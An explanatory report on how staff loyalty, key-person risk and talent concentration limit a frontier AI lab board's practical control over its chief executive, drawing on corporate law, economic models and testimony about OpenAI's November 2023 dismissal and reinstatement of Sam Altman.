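# Key-person risk and talent concentration in frontier AI labs: how hiring and staff loyalty affect who controls the company

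## What a board controls and what it depends on

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a larger one, that trains the most capable general AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI. Most large companies have a board of directors with the legal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Whether a board can use that power depends partly on the staff. If the researchers and engineers would leave with a dismissed chief executive, the directors may be left governing a company worth far less.

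In the best-known case, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

### Formal control

Formal control means votes and board seats. This section describes the rules in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, but every state has an equivalent of the central Delaware provision, according to the law textbook Open Casebook.

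Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives the board the job of managing the company, or directing those who manage it, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum can normally act for the whole board. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not reopen a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The law is therefore seldom the reason a board hesitates to dismiss a chief executive.

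Shareholders stand one step further back. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, though where directors serve staggered terms the shareholders normally need a cause. What they generally can't do is pick the chief executive themselves. *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015), a legal commentary, covers a Delaware case in which a majority shareholder tried to do this and the court struck the appointments down. An investor who wants a chief executive out has to persuade the board or replace it. (Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division sit inside larger companies, so their heads answer to the parent company's management first.)

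Founders can keep control of the board through shares with extra votes, which separate voting power from ownership. In SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive, holds enough votes to decide those elections. That is reason enough for SpaceX's directors to hesitate to dismiss him, whether or not staff are loyal to him. Staff loyalty is needed to explain such hesitation only where the chief executive lacks that voting protection or has less of it, as at Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes but a separate trust elects most of the directors.

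Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's commercial arm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Directors must weigh these when they make a decision, but the requirement does not stop staff from leaving afterwards.

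### What the board leaves to the chief executive

A board of part-time directors can't run a company of thousands of people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose corporate governance principles are widely used, recommends that the board select the chief executive, oversee top executives' pay, plan for succession and guide major spending. It adds that the board "may" select other key executives. Below that level, the chief executive and their chosen managers usually hire and promote staff, set pay and assign people to projects.

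A board also gets most of its information from the company's managers. The OECD acknowledges that outside directors don't typically have the same access to information as managers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. The chief executive also makes some very large decisions. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses the risks of a new model, but Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether it is safe enough to release. A safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company can still halt a release.

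### Practical control

Practical control is command of the people, knowledge and relationships without which the company has little value. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a standard economic account of how it can become separated from formal control. The paper distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions, and explains the separation in terms of information.

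In their model a principal (here, the board) and an agent (the chief executive) must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability $E$ and the chief executive with probability $e$. An informed board picks its own favourite, worth $B$ to it. An uninformed board accepts the chief executive's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. That proposal is worth $\alpha B$ to the board on average, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two sides' interests agree. The board's expected payoff is then

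$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where the last term is the cost to the board of informing itself.

Suppose the board is well informed on 20% of decisions and the chief executive on 90%. The chief executive's choice then prevails 72% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9$), although the board could overrule it every time. How much the board loses depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the board still gets about 85% of the best possible value, before subtracting the effort it spends on becoming informed; with $\alpha$ at 0.3, it gets about 42%. Rubber-stamping is therefore fairly harmless when the two sides want similar things. Aghion and Tirole also show that three conditions, which most boards would recognise, shift real authority downwards even when the board keeps every formal right: too many matters to oversee, too little time to decide, and several superiors who must agree before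 any of them can intervene.

In this model, though, a board that knows enough can always get its way, so the model doesn't describe a walkout. The basic version leaves out quitting because no decision in it leaves the subordinate worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole remark that quitting becomes a natural part of the model once a superior's choice can badly hurt the subordinate. An exit threat, meaning a credible threat by staff to leave together unless the board changes a decision, also works on a fully informed board. It may even work better, because an informed board can see what it stands to lose. So a chief executive can gain practical control by knowing more than the directors or by being someone the staff would follow, and better reporting to the board only reduces the knowledge advantage.

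### Why the gap may be wide at a frontier lab

A lab keeps less after resignations than a mining company, which still has its mine. American employees can generally resign whenever they like, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, won't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Much of what the staff know is also hard to write down. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research on inventors and engineers in which such know-how moved with the people who had it, so that firms gained technology by hiring from better-informed rivals. A resignation can therefore both deprive a lab of know-how and strengthen a competitor.

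Some investors already treat staff as part of a lab's value. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter criticising SpaceX's filing. The letter argued that departures from xAI, together with Musk's remark that it needed rebuilding, might call for an impairment test, an accounting check on whether assets have lost value. The letter doesn't establish that xAI has lost value, but its argument would make little sense if xAI's value lay only in its computers.

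Still, a company's dependence on its staff is easy to overstate. When people leave, it keeps its trained models, data centres, customer contracts and well-known product. Turnover is also normal in this industry. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI after two to four years, and concludes that every frontier organisation is constantly losing operational understanding while it absorbs new people. If that's right, it also suggests that labs can survive a good deal of loss, provided people leave a few at a time. The dependence on staff may also be shrinking. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's own models produce "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly contribute to its research. This could make a walkout less damaging, but it could also make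 the company more dependent on the few people who understand and direct those models. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Two financial arrangements affect how freely staff can leave. Vesting is the schedule on which employees earn the right to promised shares. Anyone who leaves early usually forfeits the unvested shares, so each employee has an individual reason to stay. A tender offer is an organised sale in which staff of a private company can sell shares to investors at a set price. While one is pending, employees all have the same reason to want whatever keeps the sale on track, so if investors want the former chief executive back, employees may too, even if they have no particular affection for that person.

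### Key-person risk and talent concentration

Key-person risk is the harm a company would suffer if one person, or a few, left, died or were dismissed. The law has no test for who counts as a key person, but Alera Group, an insurance broker, defines one as anyone whose absence would materially affect the business. Companies can buy insurance on such a person's life or health. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX has no such insurance on Musk, although the company calls him the "driving force" behind its growth and warns that losing him could disrupt its management, strategy and relationships with customers and partners. Anthropic's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the company's risks. These warnings are weak evidence of how large the risk is, because lawyers write them partly to protect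 the company from later lawsuits and nobody estimates the potential loss.

Talent concentration is the degree to which the skills needed to build frontier models are held by a few people who work at a few companies. It can reinforce itself. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which leading companies attract more talent and secure more funding, which strengthens their lead.

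A company can have key-person risk without talent concentration, or the reverse, though people often treat them as the same thing. Key-person risk is high when a company depends on a single founder who holds the investors' trust and settles internal quarrels, even if thousands of engineers elsewhere could do its technical work. Talent is very concentrated when a lab needs a hundred researchers it could hardly replace, but if they have no common leader, the lab might lose only a few of them by dismissing the chief executive. The board's position is hardest when the hundred are hard to replace and would all follow the same person. Losing that person would then mean losing everyone who left with them, which can be a large loss even if the leader's own work is easy to replace.

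### The claim as a chain

The idea that a chief executive can become undismissable by choosing the staff has four links:

1. **The leader selects the staff.** This is plausible for founders and early hires. It gets weaker as a company grows and managers several levels down do the recruiting.
2. **The staff become attached to the leader.** They may instead care about the money, the mission or their colleagues. Some people also come to dislike the boss who hired them.
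3. **The staff could leave together.** They need somewhere to go, and an employer able to take many of them quickly. They also need some confidence that the others will go too, since a lone resigner gives up unvested shares and changes nothing.
4. **The board foresees this and gives way.** Directors may fail to see it coming, or think the threat is a bluff, or accept the loss.

A board deciding whether to replace a chief executive can weigh the expected gain against the risk of losing staff. Suppose, for illustration, that it thinks a new chief executive would make the company 10% more valuable, but sees a one-in-five chance of losing staff who account for 60% of its value. The expected loss is 12%, so the board keeps the current chief executive. If the chance were one in ten, the expected loss would be 6% and the board would make the change. Small changes in what directors believe about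 the staff can therefore reverse the decision, which gives a chief executive good reason to influence those beliefs. A board with a public mission may accept a large financial loss to prevent something it thinks is worse.

The third and fourth links can also hold without the first two. Staff who worry that their shares will lose value may threaten to leave over the dismissal of someone who never hired them and whom they don't much like. On its own, a walkout or a petition threatening one is therefore poor evidence of loyalty.

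Different links need different kinds of evidence. Studies of listed companies can count how many executives and directors arrived under the current chief executive, which is evidence about selection and, less directly, about attachment. Research on sudden deaths and absences measures what a company loses without a given person, regardless of how the staff felt about them. Records of moves between labs, and the histories of labs that lost their founders, help show whether people leave together and what the lab loses when they do. The most direct source on the board's reasoning is sworn testimony about OpenAI, which covers only one week at one company.

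The fourth link is also hard to observe from outside. If directors foresee a walkout clearly enough, they never try to dismiss the chief executive. Outsiders then see a stable company with a long-serving leader, just as they would if the board were content.

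## OpenAI in November 2023: what testimony and documents show

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff then demanded him back. The directors either didn't foresee a walkout or didn't believe one would happen, so outsiders got to see a conflict they usually can't. Most of the first-hand evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought in 2024. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. The dismissal was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty, and the people involved had to testify about it.

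Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he planned to appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court never decided who was telling the truth about November 2023, and almost every witness had an interest in the answer. Altman was a defendant, as was Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats over the affair. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, still held shares in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Messages and memos from the time are therefore better evidence than memories from two or three years later.

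### The dispute with Musk in 2017 and 2018

OpenAI's founders were already in dispute over control in 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit. They wanted a for-profit arm that could raise money for computing power, and Musk, the biggest donor, wanted to control that arm. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90% of the equity and later for less, though always a majority. Musk said his control would be temporary but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

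The other founders refused. Altman had every reason to make Musk look bad, but his account matches what Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser close to Musk, said at the time. In September 2017 she told the head of Musk's family office that Brockman and Sutskever didn't want Musk or anyone else in control and were "holding firm" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

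Musk cut off his quarterly donations of $5 million, proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, and left in February 2018. At a staff meeting about his departure, employee Joshua Achiam told him that his plan to race ahead elsewhere sounded unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Altman testified that Musk's exit lifted morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, as Ruwitch reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). According to Altman's account in Tech Brew, that approach included ranking researchers by accomplishments and cutting many of them.

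Musk had the money, but he lost to the founders who could do the work. They found another backer in Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, whereas Musk had to build a research team from scratch. A few founders therefore had practical control without needing a loyal workforce or a petition.

People around Musk already suspected that Altman was buying loyalty. In August 2017 the head of Musk's family office warned him by email that Altman had given Brockman a deal worth $10 million, and that Brockman would naturally feel "greater allegiance toward Sam". Brockman denied concealing the arrangement. Altman testified that he gave early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of" the $3.75 million he had donated to the non-profit. Such generosity could plausibly create loyalty, but the only person who expressed that opinion at the time was an aide to Musk, Altman's rival.

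### How the directors came to dismiss Altman

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had waited because removal wasn't feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, and three independent directors: Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. If all six voted, a majority was four, so Sutskever needed all three independent directors.

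Altman had meanwhile been trying to influence who sat on the board. In a deposition excerpted in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), Toner testified that Altman suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, although by her account the conflict fell short of the standard the directors had agreed on. She also testified that Altman contributed to a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert, and that he generally proposed candidates with commercial start-up backgrounds instead. Toner was not a neutral witness. But if Altman had put a friendly director in D'Angelo's seat, the board would have split three against three, and he would not have needed staff to rescue him.

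The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and didn't send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded that he hadn't checked her accounts with the other people named in them. He also called the board's process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

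McCauley confirmed six incidents that counted against Altman. He had been slow to act on the safety expert. He had told directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to the model GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. He hadn't disclosed a test release of GPT-4 in India that skipped the safety board's review, and he hadn't told directors about ChatGPT before its launch. He had claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley said was false. He had also misreported the legal department's advice on whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review.

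Altman testified that he was "not trying to deceive the Board" and attributed the affair to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust. Toner told the court that no single incident led to the board's decision, and that the directors were reacting to a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, as quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

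### The five days

The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November and announced it on Friday, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told them this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Murati became interim chief executive. Sutskever had worked with the employees for years but misjudged their reaction. He said in his deposition that he hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way".

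Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about this and that the other directors were much more open to it. He wasn't sure which side had approached the other. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that losing Altman would destroy the company, and that this outcome would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Threats of resignation give little leverage over a director who holds that view.

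On Sunday Altman returned to the office to negotiate and posted a picture of himself wearing a guest badge (Fortune, 2023). The directors refused to reinstate him. They replaced Murati, who by then openly supported Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Around midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

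The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. Investors were exploring a lawsuit, and rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Even so, the directors were ready to test whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. The directors agreed to Altman's return late on Tuesday.

Murati's text messages suggest a possible reason the directors gave way after holding out for four days. She told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and didn't want his "hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence, the AI of roughly human level or better that OpenAI hoped to build. If so, ordinary resignations would not have changed their minds. But employees were threatening to join Microsoft and continue the same work under Altman, so he would have kept leading it at a company where these directors had no vote.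 This is an inference from one executive's messages, but it would explain why directors willing to see the company destroyed still had a reason to settle.

### The letter

Employees wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" and were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman, and complained about the replacement of Murati. Otherwise, they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. This wording did not commit employees who signed to leave if the directors refused.

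More than 500 employees had signed by late Monday morning on the American east coast, out of a workforce that reporters put at between 700 and 770. The Irish Times counted 747 signatures out of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of Monday. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) gives a final figure of more than 750.

Murati was the first to sign the letter. She called it "our petition" in a message to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, so she evidently saw herself as one of its organisers. Altman asked her whether it was time to send it to the board, so he was discussing the timing of a supposedly independent staff protest with its first signatory. Investors may also have been involved. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter.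 She didn't name the firm or her source, so this is weaker evidence than the messages.

Staff can sincerely support a petition that executives organise, and 747 people would be hard to manipulate in one day, so this evidence doesn't show that the letter was fake. But the dismissed chief executive took part in the campaign, and directors who saw the letter as a spontaneous verdict on their decision would have given it too much weight.

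### Altman's part in hiring

The best evidence that Altman selected the staff is his own statement on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2023, eight months before the dismissal. He said he spent a third of his time on hiring and added, "I still approve every single hire at OpenAI." If this was accurate, he had more say over recruitment than most heads of companies with several hundred employees.

It is hard to tell how much more. If OpenAI made 300 hires a year and Altman worked 60 hours a week, a third of his time would come to about 1,000 hours a year, or a little over three hours per hire, including time spent on candidates who never joined. That is enough to interview finalists and persuade the most wanted ones to join, but managers would still have done most of the choosing. There is no firm public evidence of how often Altman rejected someone his managers wanted, or whether he looked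 for personal loyalty.

Brockman testified that in 2015 he and Altman spoke at an off-site meeting in Napa, California, to ten people they hoped to recruit. One of the ten was Sutskever, who wrote the memo against Altman eight years later.

If Altman approved every hire, his approval also can't explain why 747 employees signed the letter and about 23 didn't. To test whether selection produced loyalty, a researcher would need to compare employees Altman had personally recruited with others who had barely met him. The researcher would also need a measure of support that varied more among employees than the letter, which nearly everyone signed.

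### Why staff signed

Loyalty to Altman is the obvious explanation, and evidence supports it. Employees asked for him back and said they would follow him to another company. Hundreds posted hearts online in his support. Employees also showed no interest in giving Shear a chance, although a new chief executive who had no part in the dismissal might have suited people who only wanted calm.

Almost everyone signed the staff letter, so a signature is very little evidence of personal loyalty to Altman. Suppose half the staff were loyal to him and 99% of them signed, while 95% of the others signed for different reasons. Total support would be 97%, the figure the Irish Times reported, but loyalists would make up only 51% of the signatories, compared with 50% of all staff.

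Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not they were loyal to him. The investment firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy staff shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had yet sent the money. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She gives the valuation but no total for the shares on sale, so it is uncertain how much employees immediately stood to lose.

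What staff held altogether is clearer. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella during that week's talks that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, as Heath reports. Spread over 770 people, the lower figure is about $32 million each. Actual holdings were surely very unequal, but few employees could have been indifferent to what happened to the company's value. (OpenAI did complete a share sale in early 2024, at a valuation of about $80 billion.)

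Money explains why staff wanted Altman back better than it explains why they were prepared to leave. Anyone who resigned before the share sale would have given up the chance to sell at OpenAI's price and relied on Microsoft to make up the difference. Creator Economy's *OpenAI*, a newsletter article that also argues that the company's culture mattered, reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer had promised to match their pay. But Lightcap's message shows that the cost of replacing their shares was still under discussion. Someone who cared only about money would have done best to sign the letter and hope never to have to leave.

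Fear that the company would collapse is the motive with the strongest support in testimony. Murati told the court that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had good reason to offer a respectable motive in hindsight, but her messages from the time are consistent with it. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement to hold the team together, so that OpenAI wouldn't "lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk). Customers were contacting OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Cohere, and the head of Salesforce was publicly offering to match researchers' salaries.

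OpenAI was in danger chiefly because its employees might leave, and each resignation or threat to resign gave the others more reason to go. Economic models of collective exit describe this process. Even an employee with no opinion about Altman could reasonably conclude that bringing him back was the quickest way to keep people from leaving.

The directors made things worse by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, and called the directors' conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Employees complained in the letter that they still had no clear reason. If the directors had published even two or three of McCauley's incidents, some staff might have hesitated. But the employees demanded that the directors resign, rather than asking for an explanation or an independent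 inquiry, so it isn't obvious that any explanation would have satisfied them by Monday.

Pressure from colleagues is likely but hard to prove. The hearts were public, so a missing one was visible, and it is awkward not to sign a list that most of one's managers and teammates have signed. Signatures rose from about 500 to 747 over the rest of Monday, which could be because late signers were following early ones or because some people woke up later. In the clearest report of pressure, staff pushed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Ordinary employees have said much less, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred people who left from criticising the company.

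Microsoft's job guarantee made the employees' threat to leave believable, although, unlike the other explanations, it doesn't explain why they wanted Altman back. Without it, 770 people would have needed to find new employers one by one, and the directors could have expected most of them to stay. Microsoft offered all of them jobs under Altman, and it already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The offer also made signing less risky, because anyone who angered the directors had another job available. Few other labs in trouble could count on such an offer. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI and badly needed the team to stay together.

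I think the guarantee and fear of collapse together explain the near-unanimity better than loyalty does, though no employee survey exists to settle the question. Loyalty is more useful for explaining why the demand was for Altman rather than some other executive.

### Sutskever and Murati

Two signatories had helped to bring about the dismissal, which makes them the best test of what a signature meant.

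Sutskever signed out of fear for the company rather than affection for Altman. He had wanted Altman dismissed, written the case against him and voted to remove him. He changed sides after Microsoft offered to hire everyone and most of the staff threatened to quit, and told the court that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as Hemmadi reports in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (2026). Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he also called his support for reinstatement a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

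His choices make sense if he preferred OpenAI without Altman to OpenAI with Altman, and preferred either to an OpenAI that was ruined or run by Anthropic. By Monday he seems to have thought his first choice was gone, so he took the second, which he could do without changing his opinion of Altman.

Sutskever may have had other motives. He had about $4 billion in vested shares, though he testified that he wasn't worried about losing them. Staff had also pressed him to change his mind. According to Calcalist, he told the court that he had avoided the internet that weekend and at first didn't know about the revolt. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the reports of pressure, unless colleagues reached him in person.

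Sutskever's signature showed staff and investors that the board had split, but it couldn't reverse the decision by itself. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, and the other three were still a majority. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and gave the signature as the reason.

Murati's position is harder to determine. In September 2022 she wrote Altman a list of complaints about "constant panic" and changing priorities. She passed screenshots to Sutskever, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns materially advanced the board's own. Isaac (2024) reported that Murati took her concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before the dismissal, an account she strongly disputed at the time. Yet she accepted the post of interim chief executive, rehired Altman while in that post, told him she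 hoped Nadella could "undo this", and put her name at the top of the letter.

She explained in her testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, that her complaints were "completely management related", and that the directors had followed a process nobody could trust. Her account is coherent, since plenty of people complain bitterly about a boss and would still be alarmed to see the boss fired overnight.

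Toner thought Murati was protecting herself. She described Murati as "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and said she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising "that she was the wind". One of Murati's own messages supports Toner's view. Murati told Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive, so she knew more about their grounds than almost anyone else at the company. Meanwhile, hundreds of employees were signing a letter that complained of not being told. If Murati had shared what she knew, she would also have had to admit her own part in the dismissal.

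Either way, Sutskever and Murati could have acted as they did without personal loyalty to Altman. This is more worrying for a board than devotion would be. Directors can try to estimate how many employees are devoted to the chief executive, but that estimate could miss people like Sutskever and Murati, who were among Altman's sharpest internal critics and still ended up asking for him back.

### What changed afterwards

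Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's independence, because Altman had proposed him for the board before the dismissal and Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man.

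Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by an outside law firm, WilmerHale. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company. The last finding matches Sutskever's testimony and is directly relevant to the fourth link of the chain, since the board didn't foresee the threat and so didn't give way in advance. OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that this secrecy troubled her more than anything else about the affair.

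Trust and safety also overlapped more than the review's distinction between them suggests. Four of McCauley's six incidents concerned safety reviews or the appointment of a safety expert. Even if the directors had no objection to any particular product, they may have concluded that they couldn't oversee safety if the chief executive misinformed them about it.

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when three new directors also joined. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Zico Kolter, an AI safety professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024 and now chairs the safety committee. He sits only on the board of the non-profit that controls the company, which is meant to limit his exposure to commercial pressure. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the non-profit's board in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker.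 The old board had considered Christiano as a candidate before it deadlocked over appointments in 2023.

These changes address what directors know and whom they can trust to tell them, but do little about an exit threat.

Both of the signatories who had worked against Altman resigned within a year of signing, Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati in September 2024. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) describes Murati's departure as a shock. Each then founded a company. Murati testified that her problems with Altman had continued after his return. *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's July 2026 chart of the company's leadership, mentions departures of senior technical and research leaders in recent years, but there is no reliable public count of the leading signatories among them.

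Palazzolo also puts the workforce at roughly 4,500. Even if all 747 had stayed, they would make up only about a sixth of it, so most current employees have never had to choose between Altman and a board.

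## Economic models of why staff side with a leader

Economists have modelled several good reasons staff can have for siding with a leader they don't much like. They had advertising agencies, film studios, steelmakers and law firms in mind, but their models are still useful for AI labs because each depends on conditions that a particular lab may or may not meet.

### What a leader would take along

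The older economic theory traces power inside companies to ownership. No contract covers every situation, so people who work together often have to bargain over something nobody foresaw, and whoever owns the machines can refuse to let the others use them. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that control of access to a "critical resource" can be a better source of power than ownership. The resource might be an idea, a set of clients or one person's talent.

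In their account, someone who controls such a resource lets an employee work with it, and the employee learns skills that are worth more alongside that resource than anywhere else. This gives the employee some bargaining power, because their departure would now be a loss, but also a reason to follow whoever controls the access. An employee who doesn't specialise gains no power, whereas someone who received ownership would have power either way. If this is right, people who decide who gets to work on what should acquire followers, even if they own nothing.

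Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise* illustrates this with a brokerage that gives a new broker some leads. At first the broker is worth little to the firm, because it could give the leads to someone else. Once the broker has turned them into client relationships, the firm needs the broker. The broker also needs the firm, unless the clients would follow the broker to a competitor.

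The same article describes a case in which clients did follow departing executives. In 1994, American fund managers who held 30% of the shares in the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi opposed a generous option package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, several key executives resigned, and together they started a rival agency that soon won many of the important accounts. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, argue that the directors should have acted much earlier by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients. Most boards leave such decisions to management, and the Saatchi & Saatchi directors gave up their power by doing so.

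A frontier lab's critical resources include its computers, trained models and code, all of which the company owns. A chief executive who decides which team gets computing time has a lot of power over researchers, but a successor inherits that power immediately. A departing leader can take only what depends on them personally, such as investors' confidence, a research plan that few people fully understand, or a team that is used to working together.

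That protects the board only while nobody else will supply the computers. Rajan and Zingales argue that better access to finance has made it easier for a group of managers to break away and replicate their employer's assets. They cite a finding that 71% of the firms on the Inc 500, a list of fast-growing young companies, were founded by people exploiting an opportunity that their previous employer had created. Frontier labs need far more capital than most of those firms did, so a breakaway group needs a very rich backer, as OpenAI's staff had in Microsoft. Investors also have reason to want a company that doesn't depend on anyone in particular. Rajan (2012) argues that founders who want outside finance must commit to making the people in the firm, including themselves, replaceable.

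A chief executive may prefer to be hard to replace. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, model a manager who owns few shares and spends the company's money on projects that the manager can run better than any likely replacement. The board allows the spending because it either knows too little to judge the projects or likes the strategy. The company can't get the money back afterwards. The board then compares the company's profits under this manager with its likely profits under someone else, and the manager's pay rises with the gap.

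Let $I$ be the amount invested and $R(I)$ the profit it yields per unit of managerial ability, which rises with $I$ but ever more slowly. If the manager's ability is $a_m$ and the replacement's is $a_r$, the gap is

$$G(I) = (a_m - a_r)\,R(I)$$

If each unit of investment costs $p$, the company's value before the manager's pay is highest when $a_m R'(I) = p$. At that point, a little more investment hardly changes the company's value but still widens the gap. The manager therefore keeps investing, because other shareholders bear most of the waste.

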